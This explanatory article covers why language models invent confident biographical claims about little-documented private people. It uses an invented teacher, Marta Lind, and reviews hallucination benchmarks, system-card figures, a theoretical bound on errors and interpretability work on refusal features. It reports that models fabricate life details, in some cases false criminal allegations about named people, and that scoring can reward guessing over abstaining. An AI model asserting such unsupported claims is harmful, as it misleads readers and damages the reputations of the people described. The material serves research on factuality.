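# How language models turn sparse personal fragments into confident biographical claims

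## What counts as an unsupported claim about a person

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. People use these chatbots to look up other people, such as a job applicant, a new neighbour or someone named on an old photograph. A model's training text includes thousands of biographical pages about a head of state but almost nothing about most people, perhaps a staff list or one forum post. When asked about someone in the second group, a model may reply that it lacks the information, or it may write a fluent account of a career, a marriage and an illness in the same confident tone it would use for the head of state. Some statements in that account will be true and some false, and many can't be checked because no relevant record exists.

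### Where the words come from

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model might put 44% on "all", 33% on "the", 15% on "your" and 8% on "that". The program draws one token in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the probability of "the" is now 77%. Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next, including the reasoning trace, the working text that many current models produce on the way to an answer. This loop does not by itself check statements against the world. The text a model first learns from doesn't provide that check either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text contains only examples of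 fluent language, with no labels for true and false.

A language model can get facts about a particular person from three sources. The first is parametric memory, which is what the model can recall from its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Jurafsky and Martin write that recall sometimes fails even when the weights hold the correct fact. The second is retrieval, which means fetching documents, for instance by web search, and placing them in the model's input. The third is the user, who may type or upload fragments. A fragment is a small, isolated piece of information about a person, such as a name, a job listing or one post.

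*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three possible conflicts: between supplied text and parametric memory, between supplied texts, and within parametric memory, which shows up as different answers to rewordings of the same question. Memory is unlikely to conflict with supplied text about someone with almost no published biography, because the model has memorized almost nothing about them. But its weights still encode patterns about people in general, such as their teachers, illnesses and house moves, and these patterns shape its output probabilities even when it has no more facts about the individual.

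### One sentence about Marta Lind

Marta Lind, an invented woman, appears in three fragments online. A 2019 school staff list includes her among the teachers. In a 2021 post, she thanks a support group. A 2022 club newsletter prints her name next to a new town. A user pastes all three into a chatbot and asks who Lind is. The answer includes the sentence "After a depressive episode Lind left teaching and moved home to recover."

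The Lind sentence reads as a single event, but checking it requires breaking it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt and Dennig (2025) say each claim should be minimal, self-contained and limited to one relation or attribute. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for scoring the factuality of long answers, splits text by replacing pronouns with names, adding no information and leaving false statements uncorrected. Under rules like these, the Lind sentence splits into eight claims.

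| Atomic claim | Fragment that supports it |
|---|---|
| Lind was a teacher | 2019 staff list |
| Lind had a depressive episode | None |
| Lind left teaching | None |
| Lind moved to another town | 2022 newsletter |
| The town Lind moved to was home | None |
| Lind left teaching after the depressive episode | None |
| Lind moved after the depressive episode | None |
| Lind moved in order to recover | None |

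Two of the eight claims have support, and even those depend on the assumption that the teacher, the writer of the post and the club member are all Marta Lind. The claim that she moved also depends on the assumption that she lives in the newsletter's town. The support group is not evidence of depression in particular, since such groups also exist for carers, bereaved people, people giving up smoking and parents of twins. A teacher who moves to a new town may well teach there.

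Two of the rows are empty because of the word "after". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) separates descriptive facts, which hold in any order, from event facts. It checks the sequence of events as well as each event alone, since a text can have every event right and the order wrong. The dates on Lind's fragments don't establish the order, because they are publication dates. She may have moved in 2020 and joined the club two years later.

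A reader will probably also take "after" to mean that the depression caused the departure. The sentence doesn't state this, so the rule against adding information keeps it off the list. A split that follows the rules therefore understates what the sentence leads people to believe.

The usual score for such a list is precision, the share of claims that a chosen reference supports. For a text $y$ with atomic claims $A_y$ and a reference $C$:

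$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The Lind sentence scores 2/8, or 0.25. Merging the two "after" claims raises the score to 2/7, or 0.29, while keeping them separate but dropping "Lind was a teacher", because the sentence only presupposes it, lowers the score to 1/7, or 0.14. The score therefore depends a good deal on who splits the sentence into claims. It also gives the old job and the illness equal weight, although people who knew Lind would not.

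### Invented, inferred, or merely unrecorded

The unsupported claims arose in different ways. Nothing in the fragments indicates where Lind grew up, so unless a page in the training data did, the word "home" has no source and is a fabrication. The claim about a depressive episode started from a real cue, the support group, but went further than that cue allows. It is an unsupported inference, which is a conclusion about a person that the available evidence does not justify, whether or not it is true.

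Readers often can't tell the two apart from the sentence alone. The new town may have prompted the model to write "left teaching", or the model might have written it anyway. Heather Renze ran into a similar difficulty in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), her audit of 366 first-person daily entries that a chatbot had drafted for a book about her life. The audit compared the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, talks and other records. A language model assigned the verdicts, and independent raters then repeated the exercise on samples. Raters could judge fairly reliably whether a scene checked out, but they agreed much less on which kind of failure it was, particularly on whether an invented scene had a real setting. That is some reason to ask whether a claim has support before asking how it went wrong.

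If Lind did have a depressive episode in 2021, the claim is true but still unsupported, because the three fragments are the same as before. The model could have written the same sentence about a Marta Lind whose support group was for carers. OpenAI gives a simpler example: a model with no information about someone's birthday that guesses September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A correct guess comes from the same procedure as a wrong one, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which it is.

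Staufer and Morehouse (2026) found that, for everyday users, GPT-4o generated 11 features, including gender, hair colour and languages, with at least 60% accuracy. A good guess can count as evidence, but whether it supports a claim depends on how strongly the claim is worded. If an attribute's base rate (how common it is in the population, before anything is known about the individual) is 95%, one may say that Lind probably has it, which is a weaker claim than saying that Lind has it. Calibration matters here because a calibrated model's confidence matches the share of its claims that prove correct. Lind's fragments support "Lind may have had help with some difficulty around 2021", but not a flat statement of a diagnosis.

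The model could also have left the diagnosis out. Declining to make a claim is called abstention, and OpenAI counts it separately from accurate answers and errors. A model can abstain on a whole question or a single detail. If it writes "Lind appears on a school's staff list in 2019; I found nothing about why she moved," it answers one part of the question and abstains on the other.

A claim without support may still be true. Renze found a corroborated scene in 12 of the 366 entries and a contradicted claim in 19. The remaining 335 had neither, and some of the scenes in them may have happened without leaving a record. The audit also flagged material about Renze's education as wrong, which she then confirmed was correct. These figures come from one person's audit of claims about her own life, so the proportions may not hold for other people. Sorting entries into corroborated, contradicted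 and neither is still useful, because a true-or-false test would have required a verdict on all 335.

Data protection law doesn't fit this middle ground well. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, which assumes that someone can identify an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the accuracy principle therefore doesn't cover outputs that are harmful but not false. Lind would get little help from the GDPR. If the episode happened, there is nothing to correct, and if it didn't, she has to discuss her mental health with a company to get the sentence removed.

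### Eight ways to get a person wrong

"Unsupported" describes a claim's relation to the evidence but doesn't specify what the claim gets wrong about the person. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, a 2026 opinion paper by Magnussen and Böhme, has the most detailed scheme for classifying those errors. It sorts failures of personal-data accuracy along eight dimensions, which the table below applies to Lind.

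| Dimension | What goes wrong | A failure about Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The text contains false information about the person | Lind is married to the club's treasurer, whom she has never met |
| Role | The event is real, the person's part in it is not | The support group publicly thanked Lind |
| Relation | A real tie between real parties changes its nature | Lind was a parent at the school |
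| Identity | People with the same or similar names run together | Lind has the publications of another Marta Lind |
| Time | Dates shift, or old information passes for current | Lind joined the school in 2022 |
| Location | A place connected with the person is wrong | The school from the 2019 list is in the new town |
| Context | Words or events move into the wrong setting | Lind's "support group" was a joke about her running partners, and the model reports group therapy |
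| Inference | The model concludes something about the person, or passes moral judgement | Lind had a depressive episode |

The invented marriage belongs under "fact" because Magnussen and Böhme use "relation" only for real ties that the model distorts. One output can also fail in several dimensions. In one of their examples, Eve killed Alice in a video game, and the model reports that Eve killed Alice and is ruthless, which is a failure of both context and inference. The Lind sentence involves inference (the diagnosis), time ("after") and location ("home").

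The inference dimension covers more than the word "accuracy" suggests. Another of their examples is the output "Bob is a cruel person". They count it as a failure only because no information about Bob's character exists, without knowing whether he is cruel.

To build their scheme, Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents and the complaints filed by noyb, a European privacy organisation, but found very few documented cases. They filled the gaps with error types known from research on language models, and expanded the scheme from five dimensions to eight after discussions with experts. The scheme provides a sensible vocabulary but does not show how common any of the failures is, and Magnussen and Böhme expect it to be revised.

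Magnussen and Böhme also argue that these failures overlap with hallucination, the usual term for a model's false or baseless output, without being a subset of it. Some hallucinations clearly involve no personal data, such as a made-up fact about a bridge. They also name errors that mislead about a person but fall outside the common definitions of hallucination, such as confusing people who share a name, mistaking the current time, and giving incomplete answers. The confusion of names is a weak example, because the paper's only evidence for excluding it is that none of the three works on hallucination it compares mentions it. A slightly wider definition would include it.

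Bang and colleagues, whom Magnussen and Böhme quote, hold that an answer consistent with the training data is not a hallucination, even if the world has changed since. Suppose Lind's old school never took down its 2019 list, and a model finds the page through a web search and answers that Lind teaches there. The answer would pass a check against the page, though it may be years out of date. It might also pass the benchmark that Magnussen and Böhme propose, since they want the benchmark to focus on inaccuracies that the model itself introduces.

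### Why private individuals are the hard case

Lind is a private individual, meaning a person with little or no published biography. There are three fragments about Lind and no memoir. Magnussen and Böhme name the lack of reliable sources on non-public people as one cause of the failures they describe, and the same lack makes claims about those people hard to check. Renze is far better documented than most, because the audit could draw on two memoirs and a 353,000-word collection of her writing and talks, but 114 of the 366 scenes still had no independent source to check them against. The 12 that held up were almost all facts of her public career or stories she had told in public for years.

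Many readers can recognize a false claim about a famous person, but one about Lind may reach only a single landlord or recruiter, in a conversation that nobody else sees. Magnussen and Böhme note that such failures can occur without the affected person's knowledge. Even people with some public standing find out by luck. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, discovered that a clickbait website had printed a fake quotation from him and wrongly placed him at Cambridge because somebody pointed him to the article. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) assume without proof that a language model wrote it.

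That quotation was fairly harmless, but chatbots have also falsely described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau and the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen as criminals. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) state that fabricated biographical details and false allegations may qualify as personal data, even when a model generated them entirely, if they relate to an identifiable individual and affect that person's rights, reputation or interests. A single sentence can be enough to affect a private individual in this way. If it ascribes to Lind a stigmatized attribute (a trait for which people are socially devalued, such as a mental illness, an addiction or a conviction), it may be the only thing a recruiter ever reads on the subject, and there is no published biography to make the recruiter doubt it.

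## How often models get the facts of a life wrong

Nobody has a good estimate of how often language models make false claims about private individuals. Testers need a record to check answers against, so nearly all the measurements concern people whose lives are already documented. For those people, error rates have fallen substantially since 2023. Whether that improvement extends to Marta Lind depends on what the tests count and whom they include.

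### Scoring a biography claim by claim

The best-known method is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A tester asks a model for a biography of a named person. A second model splits the text into atomic claims, and a checker (human or automated) compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia page. Dividing the supported claims by the total gives the same precision, $f$, as for the Lind sentence. The model's score is the average over people:

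$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} f(M_x)$$

Here $M_x$ is the biography that model $M$ writes of person $x$, and $R$ contains only the people for whom it wrote one.

Suppose a tester asks a model about a cabinet minister, a provincial architect and a retired goalkeeper. The model makes 30 claims about the minister, 27 of them supported (0.90), and 10 about the architect, 4 of them supported (0.40). It declines to write about the goalkeeper. Its score is the average for the two people it wrote about, (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65, so the refusal doesn't lower it. Pooling all 40 claims would give 31/40, or 0.78, because the minister's longer biography would count for more.

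Suppose the model cuts the architect's biography to two safe claims, that he was an architect and that he worked in the province. The biography's precision rises to 1.00 and the model's score to 0.95, although the model has no new information about him. The software that Min and colleagues released can reduce this effect by penalizing answers with fewer than ten claims, but it then also penalizes a model that gives only two facts because it has no others.

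FActScore also can't include Lind, because everyone in it has a Wikipedia page. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% overall. Fame mattered a lot even among people with pages, and every model's score fell as the subjects became more obscure.

Progress after that wasn't steady. PersonQA, an in-house OpenAI test, consists of questions about people that can be answered from publicly available information. In the April 2025 system card (the safety and testing report accompanying a release) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which produces both more true claims and more false ones.

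### Biographies after GPT-5

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included results on the FActScore prompts, checked by a different method. OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each answer, then look them up on the web in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the error rate per claim.

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
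| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, had an error rate of 5.6% without browsing. So part of the drop from o3 to GPT-5 occurred because o3 was one of two models with unusually high error rates.

At an error rate of 3.7%, a biography of thirty claims would contain about one error on average (30 × 0.037 = 1.1). If errors were independent, 68% of such biographies would contain at least one ($1 - 0.963^{30} \approx 0.68$). At the 1.0% rate that OpenAI found with browsing, 26% would. But errors probably aren't independent. If they cluster in the biographies of lesser-known people, as the 2023 results suggest, fewer biographies would contain errors, but each of those would contain several.

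The grader is imperfect too. OpenAI found that a similar grader, used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. When OpenAI manually inspected the disagreements, it tended to side with the grader.

When a model writes a biography, it also selects which facts to mention, so it can leave out the schools and marriages it can't recall. When a user asks why Lind left teaching, the user has selected the fact. Tests with fixed questions are closer to this situation than tests that ask for a biography.

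### Wrong answers and missing answers

OpenAI reports the shares of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The remainder is roughly the share of questions the model did not answer.

| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

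The two small models could recall about the same number of answers, but o4-mini answered nearly every question while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half. The larger gpt-5-thinking, which made few errors on biographies, rarely abstained and got 40% of these questions wrong. Its two error rates are compatible because these questions are harder than a typical biography. A low error rate on biographies is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

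"Hallucination rate" has more than one meaning in these reports. In the SimpleQA results it is the share of all questions that the model got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, divides the wrong answers by all answers that weren't correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

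By this definition gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA rate would be 26/78, or 33%, and gpt-5-thinking's would be 40/45, or 89%. The second definition is more useful for someone like Lind, because it describes what the model does when it doesn't have the answer.

Current models differ widely on this measure. In the October 2026 version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. That is about 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It answered fewer questions than Fable 5.1, perhaps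 because it had less knowledge, but it was almost never wrong. The test doesn't cover biographies, but if these results carry over to questions about people, Lind would be much safer with Argon.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions without search. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. OpenAI described the same pattern for o3 in 2025.

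There is some evidence that models can abstain on obscure material. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, that model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, and got 12.1% wrong. These facts are obscure by most standards, but they were all documented in an encyclopedia.

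OpenAI's 2026 figures are harder to use here. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The earlier *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported only slightly fewer errors for an earlier version of Sol than for GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. On the same kind of conversation, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for Sol. Its two measures are whether a response contains any error and whether the response repeats the flagged one. Neither shows how much of the improvement came from better recall and how much from saying less. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also complain that the Astra card gives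 almost no detail about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omits the number of test items.

### NameRank and the people models don't recognize

Unlike these tests, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) directly measures the limits of a model's knowledge of people, using a score called NameRank. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 entities in 54 groups, mostly people but also software tools, papers and companies. Each prompt contained a name and a short description of the person's role, employer and field, and allowed the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recognize them. The models had no web search, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

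Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each answer against a reference that Li and Shi had compiled. An answer counted as recognition only if it contained a specific, true fact about that exact person that a model couldn't guess or derive from the prompt. The judge could use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but had to verify a claim before accepting it. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that recognized it, so a NameRank of 0.12 means that about four models did.

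Many accomplished people score very low:

| Group | Mean NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates | above 0.95 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
| People listed as authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| People listed as authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Li and Shi argue that models recognize people whose names are attached to something distinctive and widely indexed, such as a method or a tool. A medal or a place on a long author list adds little. Among all the medallists from one Chinese informatics olympiad, even the gold medallists averaged 0.10. Citations and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation among researchers.

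Scores also varied by country, with computer science faculty averaging 0.64 in the United States, 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Differences in research output could explain some of this, but faculty at MIT and Berkeley also scored higher than faculty at two other Californian campuses with similar citation counts. Li and Shi attribute the gap to how much English text there is about a person's work. A model may have little more information about someone with a substantial public career in another language than about a private individual.

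In a small experiment with 11 pairs of creators and their creations, Li and Shi added the creation's name to the prompt. Recognition of the creator didn't rise (the mean change was −0.01). Under an earlier scoring rule it had appeared to, because the models got credit for repeating the added fact. By the same logic, a model given Lind's three fragments can write more about her without recalling anything more about her.

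Li and Shi also ran invented people through the whole procedure as a control. The invented people scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses contribute almost nothing to the scores of real people. A model scores zero whether it answers "unknown" or writes 150 fluent words about an imaginary medallist, so these low scores aren't evidence that the models kept quiet about people who don't exist. Li and Shi describe the bottom of the scale as "silent, not misleading", but a model that scores zero may still mislead. They mention that some models never refuse and confidently fabricate, while others decline. For Lind, this difference matters more than the recognition score. About 32 of the 36 models don't recognize a typical olympiad gold medallist, and the score doesn't measure how many of the 32 write a biography anyway.

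Could a user simply ask the model how well it knows someone? Li and Shi had models from three vendors choose which of two entities they recognized better. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry scale, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each entity $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The combined ranking matched measured recognition well, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). But each model's ranking correlated with how widely the whole panel recognized a name (about 0.6) and was almost unrelated to that model's own record on the entities it demonstrably recognized (about 0). Rankings from the three vendors correlated with each other at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected general fame.

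The near-zero correlation covers only entities the model knew, and correlations tend to be lower over such a narrow range. The result is still a reason to distrust a model's statement that it knows one minor figure better than another. The self-reports were reliable in one respect, since the model almost never chose a fictional name over one it knew.

### One academic and 33 answers

In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026), a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the false statements himself. His knowledge of his own life gave him a better reference than any tester working from Wikipedia would have. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the full results list 33. Of these, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models with the most errors included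 Grok 4, with nine, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b, with at least ten.

The errors were mostly in the ordinary details of an academic biography. Models gave the wrong birth year (1978 instead of 1981), placed his doctorate at the wrong university, and credited him with tools that other people had built. Three models falsely described him as the winner of a European Research Council grant. Five each invented a different name for his research group, with a plausible abbreviation. Most of these errors are flattering, and a recruiter would have no reason to doubt any of them.

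The models that made no errors in this test either recalled correct facts or said little. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, eight times the length, and made the most. Because Monperrus counts errors without dividing by the number of claims, the ranking partly reflects length. One model outside the ranking, Qwen3-235B, answered that there was no widely recognized figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct but treats the lack of a biography as a different kind of failure. For a private individual, Qwen's answer would often be the best one available.

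Newer models weren't consistently more accurate either. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four. GPT-5 made none, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. With one prompt about one person, differences of this size could easily be noise.

### From documented people to private ones

Monperrus argues that, because he isn't widely known, the test represents queries about average individuals. This seems too optimistic, because he publishes research under a name that nobody else is known to share, and most people have neither publications nor such a distinctive name. Computer science faculty also average 0.55 on NameRank.

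Models may not do worse on people with even fewer traces. A model might abstain when it doesn't recognize a name, but know enough about a half-known academic to add plausible errors to correct facts. Error rates would then peak around people like Monperrus and be fairly low for Lind. But models that always produce a biography would do worst on Lind, because with nothing relevant in parametric memory, their claims could be true only by luck. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and the prompt. NameRank explicitly offered "unknown" as an answer, while a user who pastes in three fragments and asks who Lind is doesn't offer that option.

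Browsing is also likely to help less with private people. A search for someone with a Wikipedia page will usually find the page, which largely explains why o3's error rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7%. A search for Lind would find the same staff list, post and newsletter that the user already had. The model's training is unlikely to supply the missing facts. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce personal information, which protects privacy but leaves the model with fewer facts about private people.

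Errors about a private life are hard to count because there is no reference text to check claims against. Many claims stay unresolved, which makes the error rate almost meaningless. In Renze's memoir audit, anywhere from 5% to 97% of entries could contain a false claim, depending on whether the unresolved claims are true. OpenAI's grader would have the same problem, since a web search can't settle a claim that nobody has written about.

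The people described can often say whether such claims are true, as in the audit of ordinary EU residents, but this takes their time and requires them to disclose private facts to researchers. A model can do part of the checking. Given a list of the errors that Monperrus had found by hand, Gemini 3 Pro Preview identified which ones appeared in each biography with an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines the share of flagged errors that were real with the share of real errors that it flagged). It could not find errors missing from the list, so somebody who knows the truth must still read the biographies first.

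Testers can partly avoid this problem by inventing people. If they check that no real person fits the description, every specific biographical claim beyond the prompt is a fabrication, and nobody has to reveal anything. Li and Shi have already collected such answers and recorded refusals, so their data could be used to count how often each model invents a life. That count would not cover what makes Lind's case difficult, because their prompts contain a role, an employer and a field, but no support group for a model to misread.

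## Why a model answers about a person it does not know

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

The model guessed despite the prompt's invitation to abstain. This is partly because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The rest of the explanation involves the familiarity signal, internal activity that differs between names the model knows and names it does not, and how strongly later training ties that signal to abstention.

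### Facts that appear only once

A base model, which is a model that has only been through pretraining, seldom misspells a word because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. People's birthdays follow no pattern, which OpenAI illustrates with pet photos. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled photos, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a pet's date of birth from its picture.

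*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls a fact arbitrary if nothing else in the training text helps to work it out. The paper proves that a calibrated base model must get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

The proof uses a statistical method, going back to Alan Turing, that estimates how much remains unseen from how much has been seen only once. For example, a birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect about 20% of further sightings to be of new species.

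Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday. Fifty famous people account for 800 of them, at 16 each, and 200 other people have one each. Statements about people mentioned once make up 20% of the total, so about 20% of birthday statements in further text of the same kind would concern somebody outside this group of 250. A base model that predicts text well has to allow for those statements, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will be for people whose dates it doesn't have. It can only guess these dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. Its error rate is therefore about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, even if it has memorized all 250 birthdays in the text.

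The 20% is a share of statements, but 80% of the people (200 of 250) appear only once. The 20% is also an average over questions that mostly concern famous people. If Marta Lind's birthday appears nowhere in the text, any date the model gives for it has a 364/365 chance of being wrong.

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, extended the result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

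$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate and $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

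With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for a million. It gives no useful minimum for the 1,000 statements above, because the third term alone is about 2.4. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for a very large corpus. The bound can't be raised much for a corpus that size, because the same paper describes an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

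The 2025 proof turns the base model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as invalid otherwise. The classifier's test is a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The base model's own error rate must be at least roughly twice the classifier's. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no classifier can pick out the right date, so any classifier will be wrong on about half the test. Doubling that gives the base model an error rate of about 100%, so nearly every date it produces for that person will be false.

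The theorem assumes an idealized world in which each question has a single correct answer and there is only one way to write it. That answer is equally likely to be any of the options and is independent of all other answers. The training text contains no falsehoods, and questions come up as often as they do in that text. Most of these simplifications make the bound conservative, since real text contains errors and real users ask about people whom the text rarely mentions.

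The bound assumes that facts are random, but real facts about a person are often partly predictable. A model that guesses that Lind speaks the main language of her country will usually be right. So the bound applies quite well to dates of birth and the names of relatives, but much less well to attributes with a high base rate.

It also does not explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of published articles' titles, which tend to appear on CVs, in indexes and in other articles. Models have invented many such titles too, so there must be other causes, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 review of such explanations, likewise traces errors to several stages, including pretraining, later training and the generation of the answer.

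Many facts about people's private lives probably appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala mention everyday posts and the notes of public meetings as likely sources of such facts, and Lind's staff list, post and newsletter are all sources of this kind. Developers increase the share of facts that appear once when they remove duplicate documents.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The error rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts that appeared once increased. The experimenters then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its errors, which fits the formula because a larger $\delta$ lowers the bound.

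### Why abstention escapes the bound

In this theorem, calibration concerns only the answers to which the model assigns more than a threshold probability. $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces those answers and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, the model could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down, and training usually makes improvements that simple.

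"I don't know" never counts as an error here, so a model that always abstains has an error rate of zero. So does a model that gives the 250 birthdays it has memorized and abstains on everyone else. But this second model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it assigns high probability to every answer it gives and almost none to about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text. That makes $\delta$ about 0.2, and subtracting it from a singleton rate of 0.2 leaves a bound of zero.

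People who don't know when Marta Lind was born rarely write a page saying so, and a model that learns to reproduce what people write will rarely produce such a statement either. A model that abstains exactly when it lacks the answer therefore imitates text badly. "Miscalibrated" is used here in that sense, which is odd because in the everyday sense the model's confidence would be excellent.

OpenAI holds that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that used only a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can make a language model more likely to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage that answer by giving it no more credit than a wrong one. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and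 Vempala see this loss of calibration as an expected drawback of reducing hallucination.

### A default of not answering

To answer questions about a head of state but decline those about Lind, a model needs some way to tell the two apart before it answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku might do this. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others for a given prompt.

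When the model was given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" and simply had to continue it, it wrote "pickleball". When it was asked the question as a chatbot, it apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name.

The format of a chatbot conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to the basketball player. Those activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name suppresses the default, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks information about him.

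The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, once chess. When they turned those features down, it sometimes answered the Jordan question with words like "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make it decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Anthropic took as a sign that the account was incomplete.

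The same circuit may also explain how a half-familiar name can lead to a fabrication. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by a well-known deep learning specialist, it credited him with a famous paper that other people wrote. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when they asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

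The weakness is that the switch responds to the name rather than to the particular fact requested. A model can have plenty of text about someone's field and employer without having the title of any of their papers. Once the default is off, it gives the most plausible title. OpenAI makes a related point that a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one with a little must judge whether it has enough to answer.

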